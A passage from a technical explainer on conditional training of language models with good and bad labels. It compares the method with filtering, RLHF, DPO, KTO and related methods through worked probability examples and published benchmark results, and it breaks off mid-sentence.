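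Sampling from the original distribution until a response receives a good rating would give the same probabilities. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes this procedure, called rejection sampling, as the simplest way to draw from an adjusted model. Here it would take 2.2 attempts on average, while a model trained on the labels needs one.

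A new rater would call 46% of the original responses good, and 63% of those drawn under the good label. It isn't 100% because a response can earn one good rating and then fail to earn a second. If $g$ is the chance of a good rating, the improvement for a single prompt is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[g^2]}{\mathbb{E}[g]} - \mathbb{E}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(g)}{\mathbb{E}[g]}$$

with averages over the original data. In the example, this is 0.078 / 0.46, or 17 percentage points. It can't be negative, and it is zero if every response has the same chance of a good rating. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, prove a more general result that also covers tasks with many steps. If a developer multiplies a policy by any non-negative function that increases with the advantage and then normalises, the new policy is at least as good as the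 old one.

### What happens to the bad response under the good label

Response A falls from 0.50 to 0.22 under the good label, so its probability clearly goes down. To see why, suppose the model keeps a separate table of logits for each label and starts both tables at the data distribution. Each good-labelled example raises the logit of the recorded response and lowers the others. On average, a step of size $\eta$ changes the logit of response $j$ in the good-label table by

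$$\eta\,(q_j - \pi_j)$$

where $q_j$ is that response's share of the good-labelled examples and $\pi_j$ its current probability under the good label. At the start this is −0.28η for A, +0.09η for B and +0.19η for C. A's logit falls because the updates that raise B and C take probability from everything else. The 40 bad ratings of A play no part in this, and the ten good ratings of A push it up. If A ever fell below 0.22, the average update would raise it again.

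If the developer deleted all 40 bad-rated copies of A, the good-label table would be the same. No term in the conditional training loss becomes smaller when a bad response becomes less likely under the good label. A is less likely under that label only because it is rarer among the good examples. In DPO, every comparison that A loses adds a term to the loss that favours making A less likely.

Another method shows what an explicit penalty looks like. *Unlikelihood training*, one of the alternatives in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), uses the ordinary loss for text above a reward threshold. For each token in text below the threshold, it uses

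$$-\alpha \log\big(1 - \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\big)$$

which becomes smaller as the token becomes less likely, so it produces a negative gradient. Conditional training has no such term for either label.

### Why filtering has the same ideal result

With separate tables, the 54 bad examples only fill the table for bad responses, so they have no effect on what the model does when someone requests a good one. Filtered fine-tuning on the 46 good examples would minimise $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ on ten copies of A and 18 each of B and C, which again gives probabilities of 0.22, 0.39 and 0.39.

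With a separate table for each label, the two methods match for any amount of data. With a single network, they also match given unlimited data and enough capacity, because both then learn the distribution given by Bayes' rule. So any advantage of conditional training under the good label must come from limited data combined with parameters that the labels share.

Conditioning and filtering still differ in practice. A conditional model can answer requests for several outcomes, whereas a model trained on filtered data learns only one behaviour. With numerical labels, the two methods may also select different data. Requesting a score of exactly 5 corresponds to training only on responses that scored 5, but a filter normally keeps everything above a threshold.

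Brandfonbrener and colleagues compare filtering with conditioning by bounding how far each can fall short of its ideal result. The part of the bound due to limited data is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of records, so training on all the records instead of the best 10% would reduce it by a factor of about 1.8. But a conditional model has to learn a behaviour for every return, which may require a larger network and cancel some of this gain. The researchers expect conditioning to do better only when the low-return records contain useful information about the task.

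### What shared parameters carry across labels

Bad responses usually contain a lot worth learning. Suppose every recorded answer to a medical question is accurate but rude. Filtering out bad responses discards all of them, so the model learns nothing about that question. A conditional model can learn the medical facts from these answers, and can learn from answers to other questions that the good label goes with a polite tone. Given the good label, it may then state the same facts politely, although no such answer appears in its data.

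Luo and colleagues hope for a similar effect with mixed feedback. In their example, a user asks for a Python function that flattens a nested list. A model may rarely write a version that is right in every respect, so most of the feedback contains both praise and criticism. They compare learning from this feedback with how image generators can draw a banana surfing on the ocean after learning about bananas and surfing from different captions. Similarly, a language model might learn two good qualities from separate responses and combine them when the requested outcome mentions both.

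The same sharing can also carry bad behaviour across. Let $h(x, c)$ be the network's internal state for a prompt and a label. If training raises token $j$ under the bad label, the update to the tokens' output vectors changes the logit of token $k$ under the good label by

$$\eta\,\big(\mathbf{1}[k = j] - \pi_k\big)\,\big\langle h(x, \text{good}),\, h(x, \text{bad}) \big\rangle$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[k = j]$ is 1 for the token whose probability training raises and 0 for all others, and $\pi_k$ is the probability of token $k$ under the bad label. If the inner product is zero, training on a bad response doesn't change the model's predictions under the good label. A positive inner product makes the response's tokens more likely under the good label too, and a negative one makes them less likely.

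An invented two-dimensional state shows the range of possibilities. The first coordinate represents the prompt and the second the label, so the state is $(1, s)$ under the good label and $(1, -s)$ under the bad one. The inner product of these two states is $1 - s^2$. The last column of the table compares the effect of a bad example under the good label with its effect under the bad label.

| Strength of the label, $s$ | Inner product | Relative effect under the good label |
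|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 60% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | −3 | −60% |

If the network ignores the label ($s = 0$), it imitates good and bad responses alike and produces A half of the time, which is worse than filtering. With a weak label, much of what it learns from bad responses carries over to its behaviour under the good label. With a strong label, a bad response serves as a contrast, and training on it lowers the probability of its tokens under the good label. No term in the loss does this directly, but the shared weights can still have that effect. This may partly explain why the upside-down reinforcement learning agents described earlier worked better when the requested return multiplied their internal signals, which makes the request harder to ignore.

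Good examples correct some of the leakage. When a bad response gains probability under the good label, the loss on the good examples rises, and further training reverses the change. This correction is weaker on prompts with few good examples, which is also where bad examples could help a conditional model most.

Luo and colleagues tested how well a language model can distinguish the labels. A version of Qwen2.5-7B without instruction training wrote eight solutions to each problem in a large mathematics dataset. The researchers kept only problems with both correct and incorrect solutions and sampled one of each. GPT-5-nano wrote feedback on both, and the researchers then trained Qwen to predict each solution from the problem and the feedback on that solution.

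On the MATH500 benchmark, the trained model solved 68.5% of the problems when the requested feedback praised an accurate and clear solution, and 17.1% when it described an incoherent and incomplete one. The model had solved 63.8% before training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which wasn't trained on examples labelled with feedback, scored between 76% and 78% whatever feedback the prompt contained. The trained model's difference in scores between good and bad feedback therefore seems to come from the labelled examples. Its score under good feedback improved even though half of the training set consisted of wrong solutions.

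They did not make it better than filtering, however. The table gives average accuracy in percent for the same starting model.

| | Five mathematics benchmarks | Three general reasoning benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| Conditional training | 28.8 | 43.5 |

Luo and colleagues attribute conditional training's lower scores to noise from the unfiltered examples. In mathematics, nearly three-quarters of the gap comes from AIME 2024, where the difference amounts to fewer than two problems. But filtering scored higher on seven of the eight benchmarks and tied on the other, so conditional training seems to have had a small but real disadvantage in this experiment. The experiment also excluded every problem whose solutions were all wrong. Filtering would have discarded all of those solutions, so including the problems would have given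 conditional training a better chance to show an advantage.

Robot developers have a stronger reason to keep failed attempts, because each attempt takes time on a physical machine. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained robots to fold laundry and make espresso. They chose labels over weighted regression partly for this reason, since they regard weighted regression as a form of filtered imitation that discards much of the data or gives it very little weight.

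### How the ideal result compares with RLHF

RLHF with a KL penalty also reweights an existing distribution. Its ideal result $\pi^{*}_{\text{RLHF}}$, given in the previous section, multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and divides it by $Z(x)$, which is constant for each prompt.

Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference. The reference model is the prior, and the exponential of the reward is the evidence. In conditional training, the data distribution takes the place of the prior, and the chance of earning the label takes the place of the evidence. The two ideal results agree if the data come from the reference model and

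$$r(x,y) = \beta \log p(\text{good} \mid x, y) + \text{a constant for each prompt}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the reward must be the logarithm of the chance of a good rating. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) derive this condition in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, and Luo and colleagues reach the same result for verbal feedback. The table applies several rewards to the three responses. Its last column gives the chance that a new rater would call a sampled response good.

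| | A | B | C | Chance of a good rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data, or reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 46% |
| Conditional training, good label | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 63% |
| RLHF, reward log *g*, β = 1 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 63% |
| RLHF, reward log *g*, β = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 74% |
| RLHF, reward *g*, β = 1 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 54% |
| RLHF, reward *g*, β = 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 88% |

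With RLHF, a developer can make the model favour C as strongly as they like by lowering $\beta$, which makes the exponential steeper. As $\beta$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to C. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and argue that the KL penalty is there to prevent it. A plain label has no equivalent of $\beta$, although guidance can strengthen the label's effect when the model is used.

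In practice, the reward in RLHF is rarely a log-probability. Wang and colleagues turn a reward model's scores into a chance of being good by calling a response good if raters would prefer it to a fixed reference response with score $r_{\text{ref}}(x)$. The matching reward is then

$$\log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. With $\beta = 1$, RLHF on the raw scores multiplies the odds of the second response relative to the first by about 10. RLHF on the transformed reward, or conditioning on a good label, multiplies them by only about 1.01. Raters would hardly notice the difference, and a reward model probably can't measure it reliably. Wang and colleagues got better models from PPO with the transformed reward than with the raw scores, and the models exploited errors in the reward model less.

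The transformation also matters for requests with two labels. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of being helpful and a 90% chance of being harmless, and another has chances of 45% and 99%. If the two judgements are independent, the first response meets both requirements 81% of the time and the second 45%. Conditioning on both labels therefore multiplies the odds of the first response over the second by 1.8. The two responses have the same total raw score, so RLHF on that sum wouldn't favour either.

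With an automatic test, each response's chance of getting the good label is either 0 or 1, so conditioning on that label removes every failing response and leaves the passing ones in their original proportions. RLHF with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing keeps some failures whenever $\beta$ is above zero. If a quarter of the reference model's responses pass, RLHF raises the passing share to 48% with $\beta = 1$ and to more than 99.9% with $\beta = 0.1$, compared with 100% for ideal conditional training.

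The methods also approach their ideal results in different ways. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof that the RLHF objective equals

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{*}_{\text{RLHF}}\big)$$

so maximising it minimises the KL divergence from the policy to the ideal distribution. Conditional training minimises the divergence in the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{*} \,\|\, \pi)$. A perfect model makes both zero, but a limited model has to compromise. The RLHF objective mainly penalises responses that the ideal distribution makes unlikely, so the model can leave out some good ones. The conditional loss mainly penalises leaving out responses that appear in the data, so a limited model may spread its probability too widely. Conditional training can use a fixed dataset because it takes its average over recorded responses, whereas the RLHF objective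 takes its average over responses from the current policy.

The responses in a fixed dataset may also follow a different distribution from the reference model's. Hu and colleagues used roughly 100,000 responses. A third came from their own fine-tuned model, which always chose its most likely next token, and the rest came from existing datasets. The ideal conditional model adjusts the distribution of that mixture, whereas the ideal RLHF model adjusts the reference model's distribution, so the two would differ even with a perfectly matched reward.

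Real RLHF runs may not come close to their ideal result. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from the reference.

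## Labelling responses that do not come in pairs

Much of the feedback that developers can collect is unpaired. It includes thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, automatic test results, single messages flagged by moderation tools, and responses for which the developer knows only the source model or website. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu et al., 2024) argues that such feedback is more abundant, cheaper and faster to collect than preference pairs. Conditional training can use it directly because the loss requires only a prompt, a response and a label. But a single rating partly reflects how hard the prompt was, which a comparison between two answers to the same prompt controls for.

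### Why DPO needs pairs

The DPO loss compares a preferred response with a rejected one, so it can't be computed for a single response. A developer could try to fit the policy to one reward at a time, using the reward formula from which DPO is derived. But that formula contains the term $\beta \log Z(x)$, which cancels only when two responses to the same prompt are compared. $Z(x)$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over everything the reference model might write, and a few rare, very good responses dominate this average. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) calculate in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that with normally distributed rewards and $\beta = 0.1$, a usable estimate would take about $10^{40}$ samples. Without $Z(x)$, a developer can't tell whether a given reward is high enough for training to make the response more likely.

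Conditional training avoids this problem because the network's probabilities add up to one for every combination of prompt and label. However, a prompt with only one response has only one label. If that label is bad, the model's behaviour on the prompt under the good label depends entirely on what it has learned from other prompts.

### Where labels come from

A person's rating is the most direct label, but a reward model can score any number of responses and gives finer grades. Hu and colleagues rescaled such scores without a separate baseline for each prompt, so responses to hard prompts would tend to get low labels.

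A threshold turns scores into two classes. In *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024), Jung, Han and colleagues counted a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down, which puts a 4 in the same class as a 1. A developer with a few preference pairs can use them to choose the threshold and then label unpaired responses with it, as *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) proposes. Quantiles can replace a fixed threshold, labelling each response by its rank.

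The source of a text can also serve as a label if one source is usually better than another. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adapts a model to one user by treating that user's writing as good examples and other people's writing as bad ones.

### Easy and hard prompts

Suppose a developer collects one program for each of 1,000 easy tasks and 1,000 hard ones, and 90% of the programs for easy tasks pass their tests, compared with 10% of those for hard tasks. The dataset then contains 1,000 passing programs, but only 100 are for hard tasks, where the model most needs good examples. For the hard tasks, filtered fine-tuning would train on those 100 programs and discard the 900 failures. Conditional training would keep the failures, but it would still have only 100 examples of success.

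The labels can also be misleading about what makes a program good. Suppose that hard tasks usually call for longer programs, and that longer programs do slightly better on both kinds of task:

| | Short programs | Share that pass | Long programs | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 800 | 89% | 200 | 94% |
| Hard tasks | 200 | 5% | 800 | 11% |
| All tasks | 1,000 | 72% | 1,000 | 28% |

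Over the whole dataset, short programs look far better, although long ones are better for each kind of task. This is Simpson's paradox. A conditional model receives the task as well as the label, so with enough data it can learn the correct pattern for each kind of task. On hard tasks, 90 of the 100 passing programs are long. A model that gives too little weight to the task would instead learn that passing programs are usually short, and asking it for a passing program could make its answers to hard tasks worse.

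Pairs avoid this confusion by holding the prompt fixed. If the developer collected two programs for each task, one would pass and the other fail on 18% of the easy tasks and 18% of the hard ones. That gives 180 informative pairs from each group, and within those pairs the long programs would win more often. People can also rank two failed programs, which a pass/fail label treats as equal.

Unpaired data can teach a model which features go with good ratings across many similar prompts, but they can't show directly which of two answers to a particular prompt is better. Paired data do show this, but not whether both answers are good or both are bad. Matrenok and colleagues point out that even if both are better than what the model currently writes, DPO still trains the model to make one of them less likely.

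### Labels relative to the prompt

One correction is to subtract the average result for the prompt, which turns the rating into an advantage. A passing program then scores +0.9 on a hard task and +0.1 on an easy one, while a failing program scores −0.1 on a hard task and −0.9 on an easy one. Long programs now average +0.018 over all 2,000 tasks and short ones −0.018, so the misleading pattern disappears.

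A pass scores above the average on every task and a fail scores below it, so a label that recorded only the sign of the advantage would be the same as the original pass/fail label. The developer needs either several label levels, to record the size of the advantage, or a finer score, such as the share of tests passed.

With finer scores, a quantile is another option. Matrenok and colleagues sample several responses to each prompt from the reference model and score them. The quantile of a new response is the share of these reference responses that score no higher:

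$$R_q(x,y) = \Pr_{y' \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x,y') \leq R(x,y)\big]$$

If the recorded responses resemble those of the reference model, their quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt. A label for the top half would therefore cover about 500 of the 1,000 responses to hard tasks instead of 100. But if only 100 of the 1,000 programs are correct, at least 400 of those 500 are wrong. On the easy tasks, the label for the bottom half would cover at least 400 correct programs. Relative labels spread the examples evenly between prompts, but a response labelled good may no longer be good enough to use.

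Reference responses also take a lot of computing. With ten per prompt, the developer has to generate and score 20,000 programs to label 2,000. Ten is still a small number, since on a task with a 10% success rate there is a 35% chance that all ten fail. Matrenok and colleagues found that more reference responses gave better results.

This approach suits tests and reward models, which can score the extra responses automatically. A user who clicks thumbs down won't rate ten more answers. And once a developer has several scored responses to each prompt, the data contain pairs after all, so relative labels are least available where unpaired training would be most useful. Another possibility is to train a second network to predict the baseline for each prompt. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) does this with the loss

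$$\Big(r(x,y) - V(x) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big)^2$$

up to a constant factor, where the learned value $V(x)$ takes the place of $\beta \log Z(x)$. This requires only one rating per prompt, but the network has to judge a prompt's difficulty from ratings on other prompts, and any error shifts the target for the response. Robot developers use advantage labels with learned values too, as a later section explains.

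Matrenok and colleagues use quantiles as training targets, not as labels in the prompt. Because quantiles have the same distribution on every prompt, the normalising term $Z$ becomes a known constant, $\beta(e^{1/\beta} - 1)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best possible response should become ten times as likely as under the reference model, one at about the 77th percentile should keep the same probability, and a median one should become about one-fifteenth as likely. The method also lowers the probability of most responses, but only to a fixed target, whereas DPO can always lower its loss by widening the gap between the chosen and rejected responses.

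They tested it on LeetCode programming problems, with the share of tests passed as the reward. The starting model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, had an average pass rate of 20.9%. Fine-tuning on correct programs alone lowered this to 18.8%, while DPO raised it to 30.2% and the quantile method to 32.7%. The lead over DPO is modest given the reported uncertainty of 1.0 to 1.4 points, but both methods did far better than discarding the failures. The comparison did not include conditional training.

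### Turning pairs into single labels

Developers sometimes have pairs but want to use a method that takes single labels. The simplest conversion is to mark every preferred response as good and every rejected one as bad. Ethayarajh and colleagues do this in their experiments and call it a naive assumption.

*Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows two problems that can arise when training ignores the scores behind a preference. If a response scoring 9 beats one scoring 8, the best policy for that single DPO comparison never produces the lower-scoring response, even though that response is nearly as good. If a response scoring 1 beats one scoring 0, training favours the higher-scoring response even though it is poor.

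Splitting pairs into individually labelled responses can produce wrong labels. Suppose one prompt has four responses with scores of 9, 8, 1 and 0, and the dataset pairs the 9 with the 8 and the 1 with the 0. Splitting these pairs labels the 8 as rejected and the 1 as preferred, even though the 8 scored much higher.

| | Scores labelled good | Average | Scores labelled bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
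| Splitting the pairs | 9 and 1 | 5 | 8 and 0 | 4 |
| Threshold of 5 | 9 and 8 | 8.5 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 |

After the split, an ideal conditional model asked for a good response would have a 50% chance of producing the one that scored 1. The label carries almost no information about quality, because each pair recorded only which response won. A developer who still has the scores can label responses by whether they pass a threshold, or use the scores themselves as labels. Zhang and colleagues combine score labels with DPO, which the next section describes.

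### Wrong and unbalanced labels

Labelling errors do the most damage on hard prompts. Suppose raters mislabel 10% of the responses in the earlier dataset. On the hard tasks, they label 90 of the 100 good programs as good, but also 90 of the 900 bad ones, so half of the programs labelled good are bad. On the easy tasks, only 10 of the 820 programs labelled good are bad.

When asked for a good answer to a hard task, an ideal conditional model would therefore give one only half of the time. Filtered fine-tuning has the same limit, since it trains on the same 180 examples. Having a second rater independently rate just those examples, and keeping only the programs that both raters call good, would leave 81 good programs and 9 bad ones.

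Imbalance between good and bad examples is a smaller problem for conditional training, because its ideal result doesn't depend on how often each label occurs. Losses that lower the probability of bad responses require more care, because with more bad examples than good, they lower probabilities more often than they raise them. When there are ten bad examples for every good one, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving each good example 10 to 15 times the weight of a bad one. They suggest shifting the weighting towards bad examples for tasks such as preventing toxic language, where avoiding bad outputs matters more than producing excellent ones.

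Labels based on source can be wrong more systematically. Two people's emails share a language, polite phrases and much of their content. If training treats one person's emails as bad examples, it penalises these shared features as well as the differences in style. To correct for this, Ma and colleagues estimate how much the other people's writing has in common with the target user's, then subtract a matching share of the penalty, calculated on the target user's own text. They report consistent improvements over KTO and other methods on five writing tasks. Conditional training could give each person's writing its own label and would need no such correction, because it doesn't penalise anyone's writing.

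### OpenChat

In *OpenChat*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) labelled each response only by its source. They trained Llama-2-13B on about 70,000 conversations that users had shared online, about 6,000 with GPT-4 and the rest with the weaker GPT-3.5. The text marking each speaker's turn named the source, and the developers supplied the GPT-4 version when running the trained model. They also weighted the loss by 1 for GPT-4 conversations and 0.1 for GPT-3.5 conversations.

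The paper derives this method from an objective like that of RLHF, with the labelled data in place of the reference model. If $\pi_c$ is the distribution of the data for each prompt and label, and $r_c$ the reward for the source, the ideal result is

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x, c) \propto \pi_c(y \mid x, c)\,\exp(r_c/\beta)$$

All responses from one source have the same reward, so the exponential is a constant and disappears when the probabilities are normalised. The ideal result is therefore the same as with plain conditional training. But the weights do change the balance between the sources. At a weight of 0.1, the roughly 64,000 GPT-3.5 conversations count as much as 6,400 at full weight, about the same as the GPT-4 conversations.

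Wang and colleagues tested the label and the weights separately. The table shows how often, in percent, a judge model preferred each version's answers to those of an older OpenAI model.

| | AlpacaEval | MT-bench | Vicuna-bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data, no label or weights | 78.6 | 33.1 | 46.3 | 52.7 |
| All data, weights only | 79.1 | 38.1 | 64.4 | 60.5 |
| All data, label only | 89.1 | 52.8 | 80.0 | 74.0 |
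| All data, label and weights | 89.5 | 57.5 | 85.0 | 77.3 |
| GPT-4 conversations only | 85.8 | 33.4 | 84.4 | 67.9 |

The last average is recalculated from the three scores, because the paper gives it as 64.5, which doesn't match them.

The label alone improved the average by 21 points and the weights alone by 8. The label also did better than filtering, although the lead comes mainly from MT-bench, and filtering scored higher on Vicuna-bench. In the mathematics experiment described earlier, by contrast, filtering did slightly better than conditional training on verbal feedback. One likely reason is that filtering removed more than 90% of the conversations here but only half of the examples in the mathematics experiment. The discarded GPT-3.5 answers were also mostly usable, whereas the discarded mathematics solutions were wrong.

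Some GPT-3.5 answers are better than some GPT-4 answers, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that judging quality by source may be too simple. People who used GPT-4 may also have asked different questions, so the label could partly reflect the prompt. GPT-4 judged the answers on two of the benchmarks and may have scored those in its own style higher. The researchers tried to check for this with other judges. The label clearly affected the model, however, since its performance dropped substantially when they gave it the GPT-3.5 label for generating answers.

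### KTO

KTO, or Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, also learns from single ratings, but it pushes bad responses down. Its name refers to two psychologists who described how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. Let $r_\theta = \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ measure how much more likely a response has become during training, and let $z_0$ be the reference point. The loss for one example is

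$$L_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(r_\theta - z_0))\big] & \text{if the response is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta))\big] & \text{if it is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are the weights of the two classes. In theory, $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. In practice, Ethayarajh and colleagues match prompts with responses to other prompts in the same small batch, average the values of $r_\theta$, and replace a negative average with zero. All the examples in the batch share the result. The reference point therefore follows how far the model has moved during training and doesn't adjust for the difficulty of individual prompts.

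For an undesirable response, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla L_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \lambda_U\,\beta\,\sigma(\beta z)\big(1 - \sigma(\beta z)\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x), \qquad z = r_\theta - z_0$$

KTO removes the need for pairs but keeps the negative gradient, so training still lowers the probability of an undesirable response. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that if the learning rate is too high, desirable responses can become less likely too, as happens in likelihood displacement.

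The factor $\sigma(\beta z)(1 - \sigma(\beta z))$ limits the push. It is 0.25 when $z$ is zero and, with $\beta = 0.1$, falls to about 0.045 when $z$ is 30 or −30. The push on a response labelled bad therefore weakens once the response has become much less likely, as in DPO. It also weakens if the response has become much more likely, whereas DPO pushes hardest when the model strongly favours the wrong response. This protects KTO from some labelling errors, but KTO may also ignore correctly labelled examples that are hard to learn.

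KTO did at least as well as DPO in these tests, although it uses less information. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on UltraFeedback, it scored 40.0% on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K with DPO and 53.5% with KTO. KTO still reached 50.0% when they kept only one response from each pair. With Mistral-7B on another dataset, KTO with one response per prompt won 63.1% of comparisons with the reference answers and DPO won 60.0%, a difference within the margin of error.

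These tests don't fully reproduce unpaired feedback, because the labels still came from comparisons. A response counted as desirable if it had beaten another answer to the same prompt, so hard prompts produced as many desirable responses as easy prompts did. Thumbs-up ratings from users wouldn't be balanced across prompts in this way.

Jung and colleagues address this gap with a related method, binary classifier optimisation (BCO). They give the example of a model that writes well but codes badly, which would get thumbs-up ratings mainly on writing prompts and thumbs-down ratings mainly on coding prompts. BCO trains a small classifier to estimate how likely each prompt is to get a thumbs-up, then multiplies the loss on each bad response by the odds of a thumbs-up for its prompt. In the earlier dataset, those odds are 9 for an easy task and 1/9 for a hard one. The 100 failures on easy tasks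 therefore count as 900 and the 900 failures on hard tasks count as 100, which matches the mix among the successes.

Jung and colleagues report better results on three datasets with such mismatches. But the correction reduces the influence of failed answers to hard tasks, and it can't supply the good answers that are missing for those tasks.

### How KTO compares with conditional training

The KTO paper includes conditional fine-tuning as a baseline, with one token for good responses and another for bad ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained seven models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters on a mixture of three preference datasets. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with the preferred answers in the data. DPO and a simplified, offline form of PPO did at least as well as conditional fine-tuning at every size, but the difference was statistically significant only for models with at least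 13 billion parameters. For models with up to 7 billion, none of the methods improved much on ordinary fine-tuning.

That experiment did not compare conditional fine-tuning with KTO directly. When the researchers ran the same evaluation for KTO, it did as well as DPO or better, so KTO probably outperformed conditional fine-tuning in the larger models too. Offline PPO used only rewards of +1 and −1 and still matched DPO in all but the largest model, so good and bad labels were enough for strong results with a loss that makes bad responses less likely. Conditional fine-tuning also received only good and bad labels, taken from naively split pairs, and the experiment doesn't show how it would have done with graded scores.

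No direct comparison of KTO and conditional training on naturally unpaired feedback seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, though work on unpaired training has continued. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts KTO to models that don't generate text strictly from left to right, and reports win rates of 65.9% and 62.3% on two test sets, as scored by an automatic judge. Ma and colleagues used KTO and BCO as baselines in 2026. Matrenok and colleagues compared their method mainly with losses that use pairs.

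## Training a language model on labelled responses

Any program that fine-tunes a language model can also do conditional training, since the loss stays the same and only the training text changes. Published methods differ mainly in how the labels are written and whether new responses are collected after the first round. Most direct tests date from 2022 to 2024 and used models that are small by current standards.

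### The steps in detail

A developer starts with prompts and responses, which can come from existing datasets or from the model itself.

1. Score every response.
2. Put the scores on a known scale. One way is to subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation, so that with an average of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 0.8, a raw score of 3.0 becomes 2.0. Another is to sort the responses and record only which fifth of the ranking each one falls in.
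3. Write the label before the response. The model predicts each token from the text in front of it, so a label at the end couldn't influence the response.
4. Compute the loss on the response tokens only.
5. Leave the label out of some examples, if the model also needs to work without one. The network then learns to predict responses with and without a label, and some forms of guidance need both predictions.
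6. Request the best label, sample new responses, score them and train again. This step is optional too.

The fourth step amounts to a mask on the ordinary loss:

$$L = -\sum_i m_i \log \pi(t_i \mid t_{<i})$$

Here $t$ runs through the prompt, the label and the response, and $m_i$ is 1 for response tokens and 0 for all others. Without the mask, the model would also learn to predict labels from prompts, and it might include them in its answers. In *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback*, Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023) leave the feedback words out of the loss because training on them makes the model's own output worse.

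### A score in the prompt

Hu and colleagues at NVIDIA followed these steps without the final loop. They started with an 8-billion-parameter model that they had already fine-tuned on instructions, and trained a reward model on two public collections of human comparisons. The reward model scored about 100,000 responses, and the researchers wrote each rescaled score, to one decimal place, between the marker that opens the assistant's turn and the first word of the response.

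When they used the model, they requested a score of 5.0, which they considered the better choice even though most of the training scores lay between −2.5 and 2.5. A later section covers requests for scores beyond those in the training data. GPT-4 then rated each model's answers to 160 prompts on a scale of 1 to 10.

| | Vicuna benchmark | MT-Bench | Average | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional training | 7.65 | 6.47 | 7.06 | 90 |
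| PPO | 7.42 | 6.62 | 7.02 | 730 |
| Supervised fine-tuning (starting model) | 6.62 | 6.29 | 6.45 | – |
| Filtered fine-tuning | 6.33 | 5.78 | 6.05 | 52.5 |
| Weighted regression | 5.93 | 5.31 | 5.62 | 89 |

Conditional training and PPO each led on one benchmark, and their averages differ by 0.04, which is too little to show which is better. Conditional training's lead over filtering and weighting is much larger, but both of those methods made the starting model worse. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that filtering and weighting may need more tuning, so the comparison probably overstates conditional training's advantage.

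When asked whether job creation or technological progress matters more, the weighted model answered only "Technological progress", the filtered model wrote two sentences, and the conditional model wrote a full paragraph. The conditional model may have done better partly because the label separated detailed answers from very short ones, while the other methods averaged them together or selected between them.

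The judging has weaknesses too. GPT-4 saw all five answers in one prompt, with the conditional model's answer first in the published template, and was told to consider the level of detail. Human raters ranked the conditional model first and PPO second, but they saw answers to only 100 prompts, none on coding or mathematics. They judged richness, clarity and friendliness but didn't check whether the answers were true.

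In one published example, the question was how many text messages people send worldwide in a minute. The conditional model answered 200 million and attributed the figure to a telecommunications agency. The PPO model gave 70 billion a day, or about 49 million a minute. At least one of these figures must be badly wrong, yet GPT-4 praised the first answer for relying on a report.

The conditional method takes less computing than PPO, though how much less depends on the software. It needed only 33,300 new responses during training, while PPO had to generate 100,000. The researchers also say they had not fully optimised their PPO system.

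### Repeating the process

After one round, even an ideal conditional model only reproduces the mix of responses that earned the good label. If the developer samples from that model, labels the new responses and trains on them alone, the next round starts from a better mix. Take again the responses A, B and C, which raters call good 20%, 60% and 90% of the time:

| | A | B | C | Chance of a good rating |
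|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 46% |
| After one round | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 63% |
| After two rounds | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 74% |
| After three rounds | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 80% |

Each round multiplies a response's probability by its chance $g(x,y)$ of a good rating, so after $n$ ideal rounds

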